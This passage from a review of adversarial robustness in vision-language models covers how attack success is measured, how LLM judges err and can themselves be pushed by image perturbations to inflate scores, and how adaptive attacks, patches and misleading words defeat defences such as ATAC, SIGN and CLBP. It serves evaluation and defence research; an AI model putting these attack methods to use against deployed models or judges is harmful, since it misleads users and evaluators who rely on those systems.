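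The figure of 66.4% also combines very different results across models. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, while the other three models changed their wording in 99% to 100% of cases. Some of those changes were trivial. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the text comparison counted every answer as different, but the judge found a substantial difference in only 56.2%. Liu and Lao compare each answer to an attacked picture with the answer to the clean picture. A comparison with randomly disturbed pictures would show how much rewording random noise of the same size causes.

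Errors the model made before the attack should not count. If a model is wrong about 60 of 300 images before the attack and 210 after it, the raw error rate is 70%, but the attack may have spoiled only 150 of 240 correct answers, or 62.5%. Excluding the 60 images also makes the failure curve start at zero. A targeted test should likewise exclude images for which the model gives the target answer even without the attack. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the adapted encoder attack almost never made the model name the target at 1/255, yet the model confirmed the target's presence in 8.1% of the pairs. Most of those answers were probably ordinary mistakes, since some pairs showed closely related objects.

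### How far to trust a judge

When answers are free text, a language model usually decides whether they are wrong, and its own errors move the curve. Let q₁ be the share of wrong answers that the judge recognises as wrong, and q₀ the share of right answers that it accepts. If the judge calls a share p of the answers wrong, the corrected share is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

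according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which takes the two rates from a sample with known labels. With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90, a measured failure rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 35%.

The error in the measured failure rate is largest at the start of the curve. With this judge, the measured rate would be 10% for a model that never fails, but 52.5% when the true rate is 50%. The judge's errors therefore change the median budget little, but they may entirely account for the budget at which failures seem to begin.

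*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without justification, because a judge may misjudge one model's answers more often than another's. The calibration sample should also include answers to attacked images, since these can be odd or incoherent and the judge may misjudge them more often.

Few of the studies on VLMs go that far. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as their only judge and did not compare its decisions with people's. Liu and Lao's "human labeller" was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. It agreed with their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at a kappa of 0.64 for disruption and 0.77 for insertion, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models may make the same mistakes, so these values show consistency more than accuracy.

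Some judges are given the attacked image, as GPT-4o was when it rated how natural XSPA's images were, so a perturbation can affect the judge too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 generated images that VLMs scored from 0 to 100 for how well each matched a description. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255 to raise the score. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, one kind of score rose from 63.0 to 98.6. With Qwen2.5-VL, six kinds of score rose by 8.7 to 14.3 points. Gaussian noise moved every score by less than one point, so the increases came from searching for perturbations that raise the score.

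Those perturbations targeted the judge, which is rare when a researcher is measuring another model. Three older attacks that steer an image's features towards a target changed no score by more than 1.7 points, so accidental effects on the judge may often be small. They could be larger if the judge and the tested model share an encoder. Visible changes can also affect a judge without being optimized. For example, blurring the images lowered one of Qwen2.5-VL's scores by 12 points. A researcher can avoid the problem by giving the judge only the tested model's answer and a verified description of the picture.

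### Sampling error

A success rate from a limited number of images also has a statistical margin. For a rate p measured on n independent images, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 70% of 300 images, the 95% margin of error is ±5.2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 65% and 75%. At the same success rate, the margin is ±9 points with 100 images and ±2.8 with 1,000. The standard formula for this margin fails when the success rate is near zero. If an attack never succeeds on 300 images, the true rate may still be as high as about 1%.

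With 300 images, the 95% interval for the median budget runs approximately from the budget where the curve crosses 44% to the budget where it crosses 56%. The interval is narrow where the curve is steep.

Comparisons are more precise when both attacks use the same images. Suppose attack A succeeds on 210 of 300 images and attack B on 222, a difference of four percentage points. If the two sets of images were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points. But if the images are the same and the outcomes differ on only 24 of them, with only B succeeding on 18 and only A on six, the margin is about ±3 points, and B is probably the stronger attack.

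Questions about the same picture are not independent samples. Liu and Lao's broad insertion rate of 0.76% has a margin of ±0.21 points if all 6,615 pairs are independent. The rate ranged from 0% to 1.4% across the seven pictures, and an interval based on those seven rates has a margin of about ±0.42 points, twice as wide. More questions about the same pictures would do little to narrow it. These intervals also exclude the randomness of the search, which a researcher can measure only by repeating the attack from different starting points.

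## Testing defences with restricted attacks

A defence should move the failure curve towards larger budgets. But the curve also moves when a defence only makes errors harder to find, and accuracy tables don't show the difference. Restricted attacks can help to detect such defences, and can also find kinds of failure that the designers never considered.

### Retraining the vision encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training of a CLIP encoder on attacked images. At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a perturbation δ that raises a loss, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower that loss. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the loss from category sentences:

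$$L_{TeCoA} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(F(x+\delta),\, t_y)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(F(x+\delta),\, t_k)/T)}$$

Here F is the encoder, t_k is the text vector for category k, y is the correct category, and T is a small constant. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that earlier adversarial training broke the match between images and texts that zero-shot classification depends on, and that Mao and colleagues designed this loss to preserve it.

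FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It compares the attacked image's vector with the vector that the original encoder F₀ gives the clean image:

$$L_{FARE} = \|F(x+\delta) - F_0(x)\|_2^2$$

If the clean vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the attacked one is (0.8, 0.6), FARE's loss is the squared distance between them, 0.08. FARE penalises any shift of the vector, while TeCoA penalises only shifts that make the correct category less probable. A caption may depend on details that no category sentence mentions, and only FARE's loss protects those details.

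Later methods mostly combine or extend these two ideas. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT also keeps its predicted probabilities close to the original CLIP's. AdvFLYP, the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), trains on image-text pairs from the web and keeps both the vectors and the probabilities close to the original model's.

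*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that training without text is poorly suited to defending against attacks that use text. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore add captions to FARE's loss. Their method, DAFT, adds a penalty unless the attacked image's similarity to its own caption exceeds its similarity to the closest wrong caption in the batch by at least 0.2. For example, if the similarity is 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the wrong one, the difference is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.15.

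They trained all the methods on COCO at ε = 4/255. They then tested the encoders as classifiers on 11 datasets and as part of LLaVA on four question sets, one of which, TextVQA, requires reading:

| Encoder | Classification (%): no attack / 4/255 | Question answering (%): no attack / 4/255 / 8/255 | TextVQA without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 45.3 |
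| TeCoA | 40.4 / 16.5 | 43.0 / 21.3 / 16.0 | 17.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1 / 16.8 | 42.5 / 20.9 / 16.1 | 16.7 |
| FARE | 58.3 / 21.6 | 48.1 / 23.6 / 15.2 | 26.4 |
| DAFT | 57.4 / 23.0 | 47.5 / 24.5 / 16.6 | 25.2 |

DAFT is much more robust than the original CLIP under a fairly strong attack, which uses two versions of APGD for classification and two rounds of APGD for LLaVA. Its lead over FARE is only about one point, which could come from differences between training runs. Wang and colleagues also chose DAFT's settings by comparing results on the same tasks.

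The comparison may be unfair to TeCoA because COCO has only 80 categories, while TeCoA originally used ImageNet's 1,000. In one *Robust CLIP* comparison of smaller encoders, FARE did better than TeCoA on clean images but was slightly less robust.

All of these attacks spread faint noise over the whole image. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tests FARE at up to 16 times the perturbation budget used in its training, but it also uses only ℓ∞ noise. Tests of such encoders on patches, scattered pixels or semantic edits would be informative but seem to be rare.

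Under the linear rule, XSPA's X is equivalent to whole-image noise of about 0.66/255, and a freely coloured patch over 2% of the image is equivalent to about 2.6/255 if the original brightness values are evenly spread. Both are below the training budget of 4/255, so neither should do more damage than whole-image noise at that budget. If tests showed that either did, it would mean the encoder's robustness depends on the change being faint and spread out.

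LLaVA also reads much less well after fine-tuning, so tests with misleading words should include asking the model what the word says.

### Correcting the input when it arrives

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. Test-time defences at least partly avoid both problems by leaving the encoder unchanged and instead correcting each image, its vector or the text prompt.

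*Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGN, a method that corrects the image itself. SIGN scores each pixel by combining how strongly the vision encoder usually responds at that position with how far the pixel differs from the median of its neighbours. It then replaces the highest-scoring 0.5% of pixels with the average of nearby pixels, which takes about 0.16 seconds per image.

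The SIGN defence had an average success rate above 87% across six VLMs and several attack goals, including misclassification. But for misclassification, Zhang and colleagues counted the defence as successful whenever the answer lacked the attacker's target label. If an attacker wants the model to label a dog as a cat and the model answers "horse", the defence still counts as successful, although the answer is wrong.

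The scoring rule also suggests that SIGN would miss a smooth change of lighting, because each pixel stays close in value to its neighbours and few stand out. An X covering 1.04% of the image contains about twice as many pixels as SIGN replaces, so at least half of the X would remain.

Another defence is to attack the image a second time. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which add a small perturbation chosen to move the received image's vector as far as possible from its current position. If an attacker has pushed the vector into a wrong region, this may push it out again, though not necessarily towards the right answer.

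Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, try to find the right direction. They make five altered copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. These changes often weaken an adversarial perturbation, so the copies' vectors should all shift towards the right answer. ATAC measures how well the shifts agree:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i, \bar{d})$$

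Here d_i is the shift for copy i and d̄ is the average shift. If τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the image's vector by seven times the average shift. The formula printed in the paper moves the vector away from the copies, presumably because of a sign error. Clean images should produce scattered shifts, so ATAC usually leaves their vectors unchanged.

A misleading written word would probably get past this defence. The word remains readable in the rotated copies, so their vectors are unlikely to shift towards the right answer. A patch optimised to survive rotation should get past the defence for the same reason.

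*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CLBP, a defence that adjusts images and texts together. Small trained networks use the category texts to generate extra tokens for the image encoder, then use the resulting image vector to adjust the texts. CLBP also combines predictions for 32 random variations of the image, giving more weight to predictions that agree. It averaged 52.8% accuracy over ten datasets under PGD at 1/255, compared with 2.3% for plain CLIP.

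### Attacking the defence as well as the model

Many evaluations of test-time defences compute the attack on plain CLIP and then pass the adversarial input to the defended model. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) does this and justifies it by assuming that the attacker has the public model but doesn't know about the defence. That threat model is legitimate, but it makes the evaluation a transfer test, which provides little evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

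An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search for adversarial inputs. This matters because, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018, many defences that seemed strong only hid useful gradients from the attack, an effect known as gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. Raising a value from 100 to 113 changes the rounded result from 96 to 128, but raising it to 101 leaves the result at 96. Because such small changes have no effect, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An adaptive attack applies the rounding when it computes the model's answer but ignores it when it computes the gradient. For random defences, it uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one.

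*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* lists gradient masking as one of three common pitfalls, along with badly chosen attack settings and too narrow a range of attacks. Su and Balogh's experiments with ATAC contain signs of such problems, and they investigated them in unusual detail. These are the average accuracies on six datasets:

| Attack | Plain CLIP (%) | ATAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
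| None | 60.8 | 58.1 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD, ε = 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops at the first error | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| PGD that only moves the image vector | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Targeted PGD | 0.2 | 35.4 |

ATAC is more accurate under ordinary PGD than with no attack. Its accuracy under PGD can't be its worst-case accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. Its measured accuracy of 98% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 127.5/255 can't be a worst case either. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could get more than 10% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

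Su and Balogh explain that ordinary PGD pushes the image vector directly away from the right label, so the direction of the push reveals the label. The ATAC defence can undo the attack by reversing that direction. Stopping PGD early leaves less of this information, so the attack works better against ATAC even though it runs for fewer steps.

They then designed two adaptive attacks. Avoid tries to keep the shifts scattered so that the correction stays off. Lure makes the shifts agree, so that the correction switches on, and steers the corrected vector to a wrong answer. On a partly different set of six datasets, the results at 4/255 were:

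| Defence | Ordinary PGD (%) | Avoid (%) | Lure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | 76.7 | 24.3 | 7.2 |

For TTC, Su and Balogh used attacks with corresponding aims. The TTC paper itself acknowledges that adaptive attacks can get round test-time defences.

With the new figures, ATAC's apparent eleven-fold advantage over fine-tuning almost disappears. A TeCoA encoder averaged about 6.8% under ordinary PGD on these six datasets. The ten-step PGD attack on TeCoA was fairly weak, so TeCoA's true accuracy under attack is probably lower. ATAC is still more accurate on clean images, averaging 57% compared with 33% for TeCoA.

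Liu and colleagues tested CLBP with a wider range of attacks, including EOT, and assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence. But accuracy still depended heavily on the number of attack runs. On a set of pet photographs, it fell from 85.2% with one run of PGD to 54.9% with eight, and was still falling. On the DTD texture dataset, it fell from 57.6% to 37.8%. The main results use a single run, so they probably overstate robustness considerably.

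The CLBP paper concludes from its EOT test that the method's robustness doesn't come from gradient masking, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The attack averaged only four random draws per step, and the version of AutoAttack the paper describes combines two gradient-based attacks and omits the gradient-free Square Attack. CLBP also reached 84.5% on Caltech101 without its text and image adjustments, compared with 92.0% for the full method. Much of the robustness must therefore come from other parts, possibly the random variations, which also make the gradient unreliable.

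Zhang and colleagues didn't run a thorough adaptive test of SIGN. They argue that SIGN is hard to attack because it chooses different pixels for each image. However, an attacker with access to the encoder can calculate the scores SIGN uses and see which pixels it will replace.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) adjusts the strength of its correction to each image, and reports that its accuracy stays stable as the attack budget grows, while the accuracy of earlier defences falls sharply. This stability can be genuine over a limited range of budgets, but after ATAC it is also a reason to look for an attack that includes the correction.

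### A certificate against patches

A certified defence gives a guarantee that does not depend on how strong the attack search was. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides a certificate for any image classifier, including a CLIP model with a fixed list of categories. It uses a set of square masks, at least one of which must completely hide the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

For a 224 × 224 image and a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. They start at six positions along each side, no more than 33 pixels apart. The defence then works in two rounds:

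1. Apply each mask alone and classify the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combine it with every mask in turn. If all the new answers agree with its first answer, return that answer. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

An image is certified if the classifier gives the right answer for the clean image under every possible pair of masks. No single patch of the stated size can then change the final answer. Checking every pair takes 666 classifications in this example, counting each mask paired with itself.

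One mask, m*, hides the patch. With m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the answer is right. If all 36 first-round answers agree, they are therefore right. If another mask gives a wrong answer, adding m* hides the patch and produces the right answer, so the wrong answer fails the second round. If the right answer is in the minority, m* passes the second round because every pair that includes it gives the right answer.

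According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The 62.1% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since images without a certificate may also resist every patch. A patch attack gives an upper bound, so if the best attack left 70% accuracy, the true value would lie between 62.1% and 70%.

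The certificate doesn't extend to an X that runs from corner to corner, even if the X changes only 1% of the pixels. A single square mask would have to cover the whole picture to hide the X, and two 64 × 64 masks together can hide at most about 43% of its length. Every masked image therefore still contains part of the attack, so the m* that the proof requires doesn't exist.

The shape and position of the changed area matter, not its size. If the defender knew where the X would be, a mask of the same shape would hide it while covering only 1% of the pixels. If the attacker can move the crossing point and change the angles, the defender needs masks for many more shapes, and the classifier must answer correctly under every pair of those masks.

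The certificate also does not cover two separate patches, faint noise over the whole image, or changes in lighting. Applying the method to a VLM's captions would require a rule for deciding when two differently worded captions agree.

### When one kind of robustness costs another

It might seem that a defender could simply train against every kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that this can be impossible, using a simple setting much like the following one. Each image has the label +1 or −1 and contains two kinds of evidence:

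- One strong value equals the label.
- Each of 10,000 weak values equals 0.05 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The weak values also identify the label almost perfectly, because the noise largely cancels out in their average. One attacker may change every value by up to 0.1, and the other may change one value by up to 2:

| True label | Attack | Strong value afterwards | Average of the weak values afterwards |
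|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Lower every weak value by 0.1 | +1 | about −0.05 |
| −1 | Raise the strong value by 2 | +1 | about −0.05 |

No amount of training can produce a model that withstands both the faint noise and the single change, because the two attacked images look the same to any model but have opposite labels. A model that relies on the strong value withstands only the noise, and one that relies on the weak values withstands only the single change.

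Real images needn't contain such a direct conflict, and joint training can help. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers against attacks bounded by several norms at once, choosing the most damaging type of step at each point in the attack. The resulting model can withstand all of these attacks to some degree, although it may do worse on each than a model trained against that attack alone.

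For VLMs, most of the available evidence concerns a different trade-off, between robustness and accuracy on clean images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares TeCoA encoders trained with perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. On STL10, a set of simple object photographs, the larger budget raised accuracy under attack from 24.1% to 31.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.4% to 81.7%. The drop in TextVQA scores after fine-tuning is a more specific drawback, because the encoder loses detail needed to read text.

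Combining defences doesn't simply add their benefits. TTC helped less when the encoder had already been trained with TeCoA or PMG-AFT, which the TTC paper attributes to the reduced expressiveness of those encoders.

Researchers still know little about whether training against ℓ∞ noise makes a VLM more vulnerable to patches or edits. To detect a trade-off between threat models, they would have to train separate encoders against noise, against patches and against both, with the same data and computation, and test each encoder on both types of attack.

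### The order of the tests

The tests should start with what the defence claims to do and then move beyond it:

1. **State the claim.** This includes the feasible set, the attacker's knowledge and what counts as an error. A wrong answer should count even if it isn't the attacker's target.
2. **Run a full-strength adaptive attack on that claim.** The search should go through the whole defence, average over any randomness and use several losses and restarts. It should also include a gradient-free attack and perturbations computed on the undefended model.
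3. **Check for impossible results.** Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy or rise with the budget.
4. **Run restricted attacks inside the claimed set.** These show which pixels or regions remain fragile, and also test whether the full-strength attack missed anything.
5. **Run restricted attacks outside the claimed set,** adapting them to the defence too. They show what the claim leaves out.

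Suppose a defence claims robustness to whole-image noise of up to 16/255. The full-strength attack leaves 60% accuracy, but an X-shaped attack with the same limit leaves only 45%. This is hardness inversion, so the full-strength attack's search was faulty and the true accuracy is at most 45%. If the X-shaped attack needed changes of 64/255 to reach 45%, the defence would have a weakness outside its claim, and the 60% might still be accurate.

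Average accuracy can hide failures in the full-strength attack's search. If the full-strength attack leaves 40% accuracy and the restricted attack leaves 45%, the full-strength attack looks stronger, as expected, but the restricted attack may still succeed on images where the full-strength attack failed. On each of these images, the full-strength search missed a perturbation that works. If the defence is random, the researcher should repeat the test first, in case the difference is due to chance. A simple remedy is to start the full-strength search from the successful restricted perturbation and keep the best result. On a deterministic defence, the full-strength attack can then never do worse than the restricted one.

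For attacks outside the claim, the mechanism of a defence suggests where to look first. Apart from the limits of the patch certificate, these suggestions are predictions that still need testing:

| Defence | Full-strength test of the claim | Promising restricted attacks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on ℓ∞ noise | Attacks on the encoder and on the whole VLM | Patches, large changes to a few pixels, wrinkles |
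| SIGN | Attack that includes the replacement of pixels | Smooth lighting changes, large patches with even colours |
| ATAC | Attack that includes the copies and the correction | Written words, patches that survive rotation |
| PatchCleanser | None needed for certified images | Lines across the image, two distant patches |

A successful attack in the last column shows that users need another defence if they expect that kind of change. It doesn't refute a claim limited to noise or to one patch.

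## Combining restricted attacks in a robustness benchmark

A benchmark that ranks many models has to run the same tests on all of them, whereas a researcher testing one defence can choose attacks to suit it. Its designers have to decide in advance which attack families to include, how strong to make each one, which models to admit and how to combine the results into a score, a choice that alone can change which model comes first.

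### Three ways to combine results

Suppose that two models answer questions about six pictures correctly, and that a researcher then attacks every picture with a patch, with thin lines and with a misleading word. These are invented answers after each attack:

| Picture | Model A: patch | Model A: lines | Model A: word | Model B: patch | Model B: lines | Model B: word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
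| 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Three common rules turn these answers into scores:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
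|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over the three attacks | 83% | 67% | A |
| Accuracy under the most damaging single attack | 50% | 67% | B |
| Share of pictures on which every attack fails | 50% | 0% | A |

Model A has one serious weakness, while model B has three milder ones that affect different pictures. The last rule is the per-image worst case, also called the union, because a picture counts as lost if any attack succeeds on it.

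Accuracy under the union of attacks suits an attacker who can try every attack on each image and keep whichever works. Accuracy under the worst single attack suits one who must use the same attack on every image. Mean accuracy across attacks suits changes that occur without anyone choosing them, provided each is weighted by how often it occurs. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, express this last case as an expected error over a known distribution of attacks, but for most restricted attacks nobody knows that distribution.

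An unweighted mean also depends on how many versions of an attack the designers include. If the benchmark above had five nearly identical patch attacks instead of one, model A's mean would fall to 64% and model B's would stay at 67%, so their order would reverse. Scores under the other two rules would not change. Averaging within each attack family and then across families removes this problem.

The union can also make attacks look stronger than they are when a VLM chooses its words partly at random. A model that gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, whatever the picture, would fail at least once in 20 attempts on 64% of pictures, so 20 harmless attacks would seem to break most of the test set. Asking about each unaltered picture 20 times would measure these random failures, and making the model always choose its most probable next word largely avoids them.

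### What the benchmarks for image classifiers do

RobustBench is the most widely used standard benchmark in this field, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets one ℓ∞ budget per dataset, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and keeps a separate leaderboard for ℓ2 noise. It computes new attacks for every classifier with AutoAttack, which counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column.

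In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. Those rules would exclude several test-time defences for CLIP, such as test-time counterattacks, which optimise a perturbation for every image. RobustBench's robustness leaderboards also omit undefended models. *VanillaBench* adds them to show how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy, and finds that the gap has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

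In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues measured robustness to attacks that the defender had not trained against. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has six such attacks: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of the image, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. An optimiser sets the details of each attack. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than those in heavy random snowfall but caused more errors.

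They trained 48 classifiers on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that a classifier did as well against an attack as one trained specifically against it:

| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Mean score against the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
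| ℓ∞ noise, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 noise, best setting | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise together, best setting | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

From the second row to the third, the score against ℓ∞ noise rises by 17 points while the score against the withheld attacks falls by almost five. A benchmark with only ℓ∞ noise would have shown only the gain. Training on both kinds of noise took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and added only 0.2 points.

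Dai and colleagues tested more attacks on fewer models. They ran nine attack types, at 20 strengths each, on 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. The types include three kinds of norm-bounded noise, colour shifts and small displacements of pixels, but no patches. Their leaderboard ranks the classifiers in two ways, by the mean over all 180 attacks and by the worst of them. The top three models in the worst-attack ranking are fourth to sixth by the mean.

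However, the top three models' worst-attack scores are only 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, on a scale similar to Kang and colleagues', where 100 matches a small classifier trained against that same attack. Every model's worst-case accuracy is below chance. When one very strong attack defeats every model, the ranking depends on differences of less than a point. The scores for each attack type are more informative. For example, the best model scores only 38 against elastic warping, a specific weakness that future defences could address.

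### Setting equal strengths

Any combined score relies on the attacks being of comparable strength. If a benchmark pairs a huge patch with barely visible wrinkles, the patch will always do the most damage, and the score will reflect the attack settings more than the models' robustness.

Kang and colleagues calibrate strength by what a defender could achieve. For an attack A, they train classifiers against it at many sizes and record the best accuracy at each size ε, which they call ATA(A, ε). They then choose six sizes for which these accuracies are as close as possible to those for ℓ∞ noise. A model M gets the score

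$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. If the specially trained classifiers' six accuracies add up to 360 and the tested model's add up to 180, its score is 50. Summing before dividing keeps the score stable when accuracy at the largest sizes is close to zero.

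This calibration would take a great deal of computation for VLMs, since it needs new models for each attack. It also confuses an attack's strength with the difficulty of training against it. Designers could use other scales, but none fits every family:

| Scale | How it would work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human recognition | Increase each change until people's accuracy falls by a set amount, such as two points | A misleading word hardly affects people at any size |
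| Cost | Give every attack the same number of passes through the model | A written word needs no search, while a relighting attack may try 4,000 images |
| Physical range | Allow only angles, brightness levels or sizes that someone has measured in real scenes | Faint noise and thin X-shaped perturbations have no natural range |
| Equivalent whole-image budget | Convert masks and patches with the linear rule | Lighting, rotation and words don't fit the rule |

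A reasonable compromise is to limit every attack family to strengths at which people can still recognize the content, and to use a physical range wherever one exists. The benchmark can then plot failure rate against attack strength for each family, so that readers aren't bound to the designers' choice of strength.

### Withholding some of the attacks

Once a benchmark's attacks are public, developers can train on them, and a higher score may then reflect that training rather than general robustness. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on their six attacks but encourage training on others. Because the code is public, this rule depends on developers' cooperation. To keep an attack secret, the organisers would have to run it themselves, and for a white-box attack they would need the developers' model weights.

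The withheld attacks also have to differ from the published ones in a way that affects how models perform. Moving or rotating the X in XSPA made little difference to the attack's success, so a benchmark that published an upright X and withheld a tilted one would test almost nothing new. Withholding a whole family, such as wrinkles or coloured light, would be a much better test of whether robustness extends beyond the training attacks. The organisers could publish the withheld family after each round and replace it with another.

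### Benchmarks for multimodal models

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation in this area as fragmented, particularly outside vision and language. *InfraPatch* (2026), which studies grey patches on infrared images, notes that existing evaluations typically use noise over the whole image, optimise the complete image or measure success on only one task. It instead defines a single target event for classification, text generation and yes-or-no questions, and accounts for the model's output on the clean image. A benchmark covering several tasks needs such a definition, because otherwise a changed word in a caption may count as much as a wrong answer.

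Some broad tests of trustworthiness include a section on adversarial images. *REVAL* (2025) uses PGD noise, misleading words and ordinary image corruption. *MMDT* (2025) perturbs images to move their vectors towards those of a target picture. *VMDT* (2025) extends this type of evaluation to video, with five tasks, including counting and spatial understanding.

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests robot models against physical changes. It searches for changes that make a simulated robot fail by rotating objects, adjusting the lamp settings and repositioning a printed image, such as a QR code, on the table. The search uses CMA-ES and needs only the model's outputs. It rewards changes that make the robot's actions differ from its normal ones, but gives a much larger reward when the task fails, because a robot can often complete a task in more than one way.

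OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without any change, 56% with random rotations and 83% with rotations found by the search. Its average failure rate across the four task groups was about 38% with random lighting and 63% with lighting found by the search. Random changes therefore account for over half of the added failures under rotation and over a third under lighting. The allowed rotations include every orientation, so the 56% figure probably overstates how often a robot would fail in an ordinary kitchen.

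*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on three kinds of difficult image: pictures with misleading words, unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and generated animal pictures. For the animal pictures, a genetic algorithm searched for descriptions, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", whose generated images fooled a classifier. CLIP models classified only 38% of these images correctly.

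The most surprising result is that FARE and TeCoA, the encoders fine-tuned to withstand faint noise, did worse than ordinary CLIP on both the photographs with real misleading labels and the difficult photographs. On average, they classified 32% of the first set and 34% of the second correctly. This is some of the first evidence on how such encoders handle semantic changes, and it suggests that training against noise doesn't help. It doesn't prove that the training made the models more sensitive to words, since fine-tuning often lowers accuracy on unaltered images too. Testing the models on the same photographs with the words covered, as in SCAM, would separate the two effects.

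| Benchmark | Changes to the image | Source of the test images | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REVAL* | Noise, words, corruption | Fixed; noise computed on InstructBLIP | Various VLMs | Under 1% change in score from corruption, severe losses from words |
| *MMDT* | Noise aimed at a target picture | Fixed | GPT-4V and other VLMs | Newer models in a family are more robust |
| SCAM | Words | Fixed photographs, no search | 99 CLIP-type models, 12 VLMs | Handwriting lowers CLIP-type accuracy by 26 points |
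| *Eva-VLA* | Rotation, lighting, placement of a printed image | New search for each model | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, π0.5 | OpenVLA fails in 83% of runs under searched rotations |
| Jia and colleagues | Words, difficult photographs, generated scenes | Fixed | 22 CLIP-type models and VLMs | Noise-trained CLIP does worse than ordinary CLIP |

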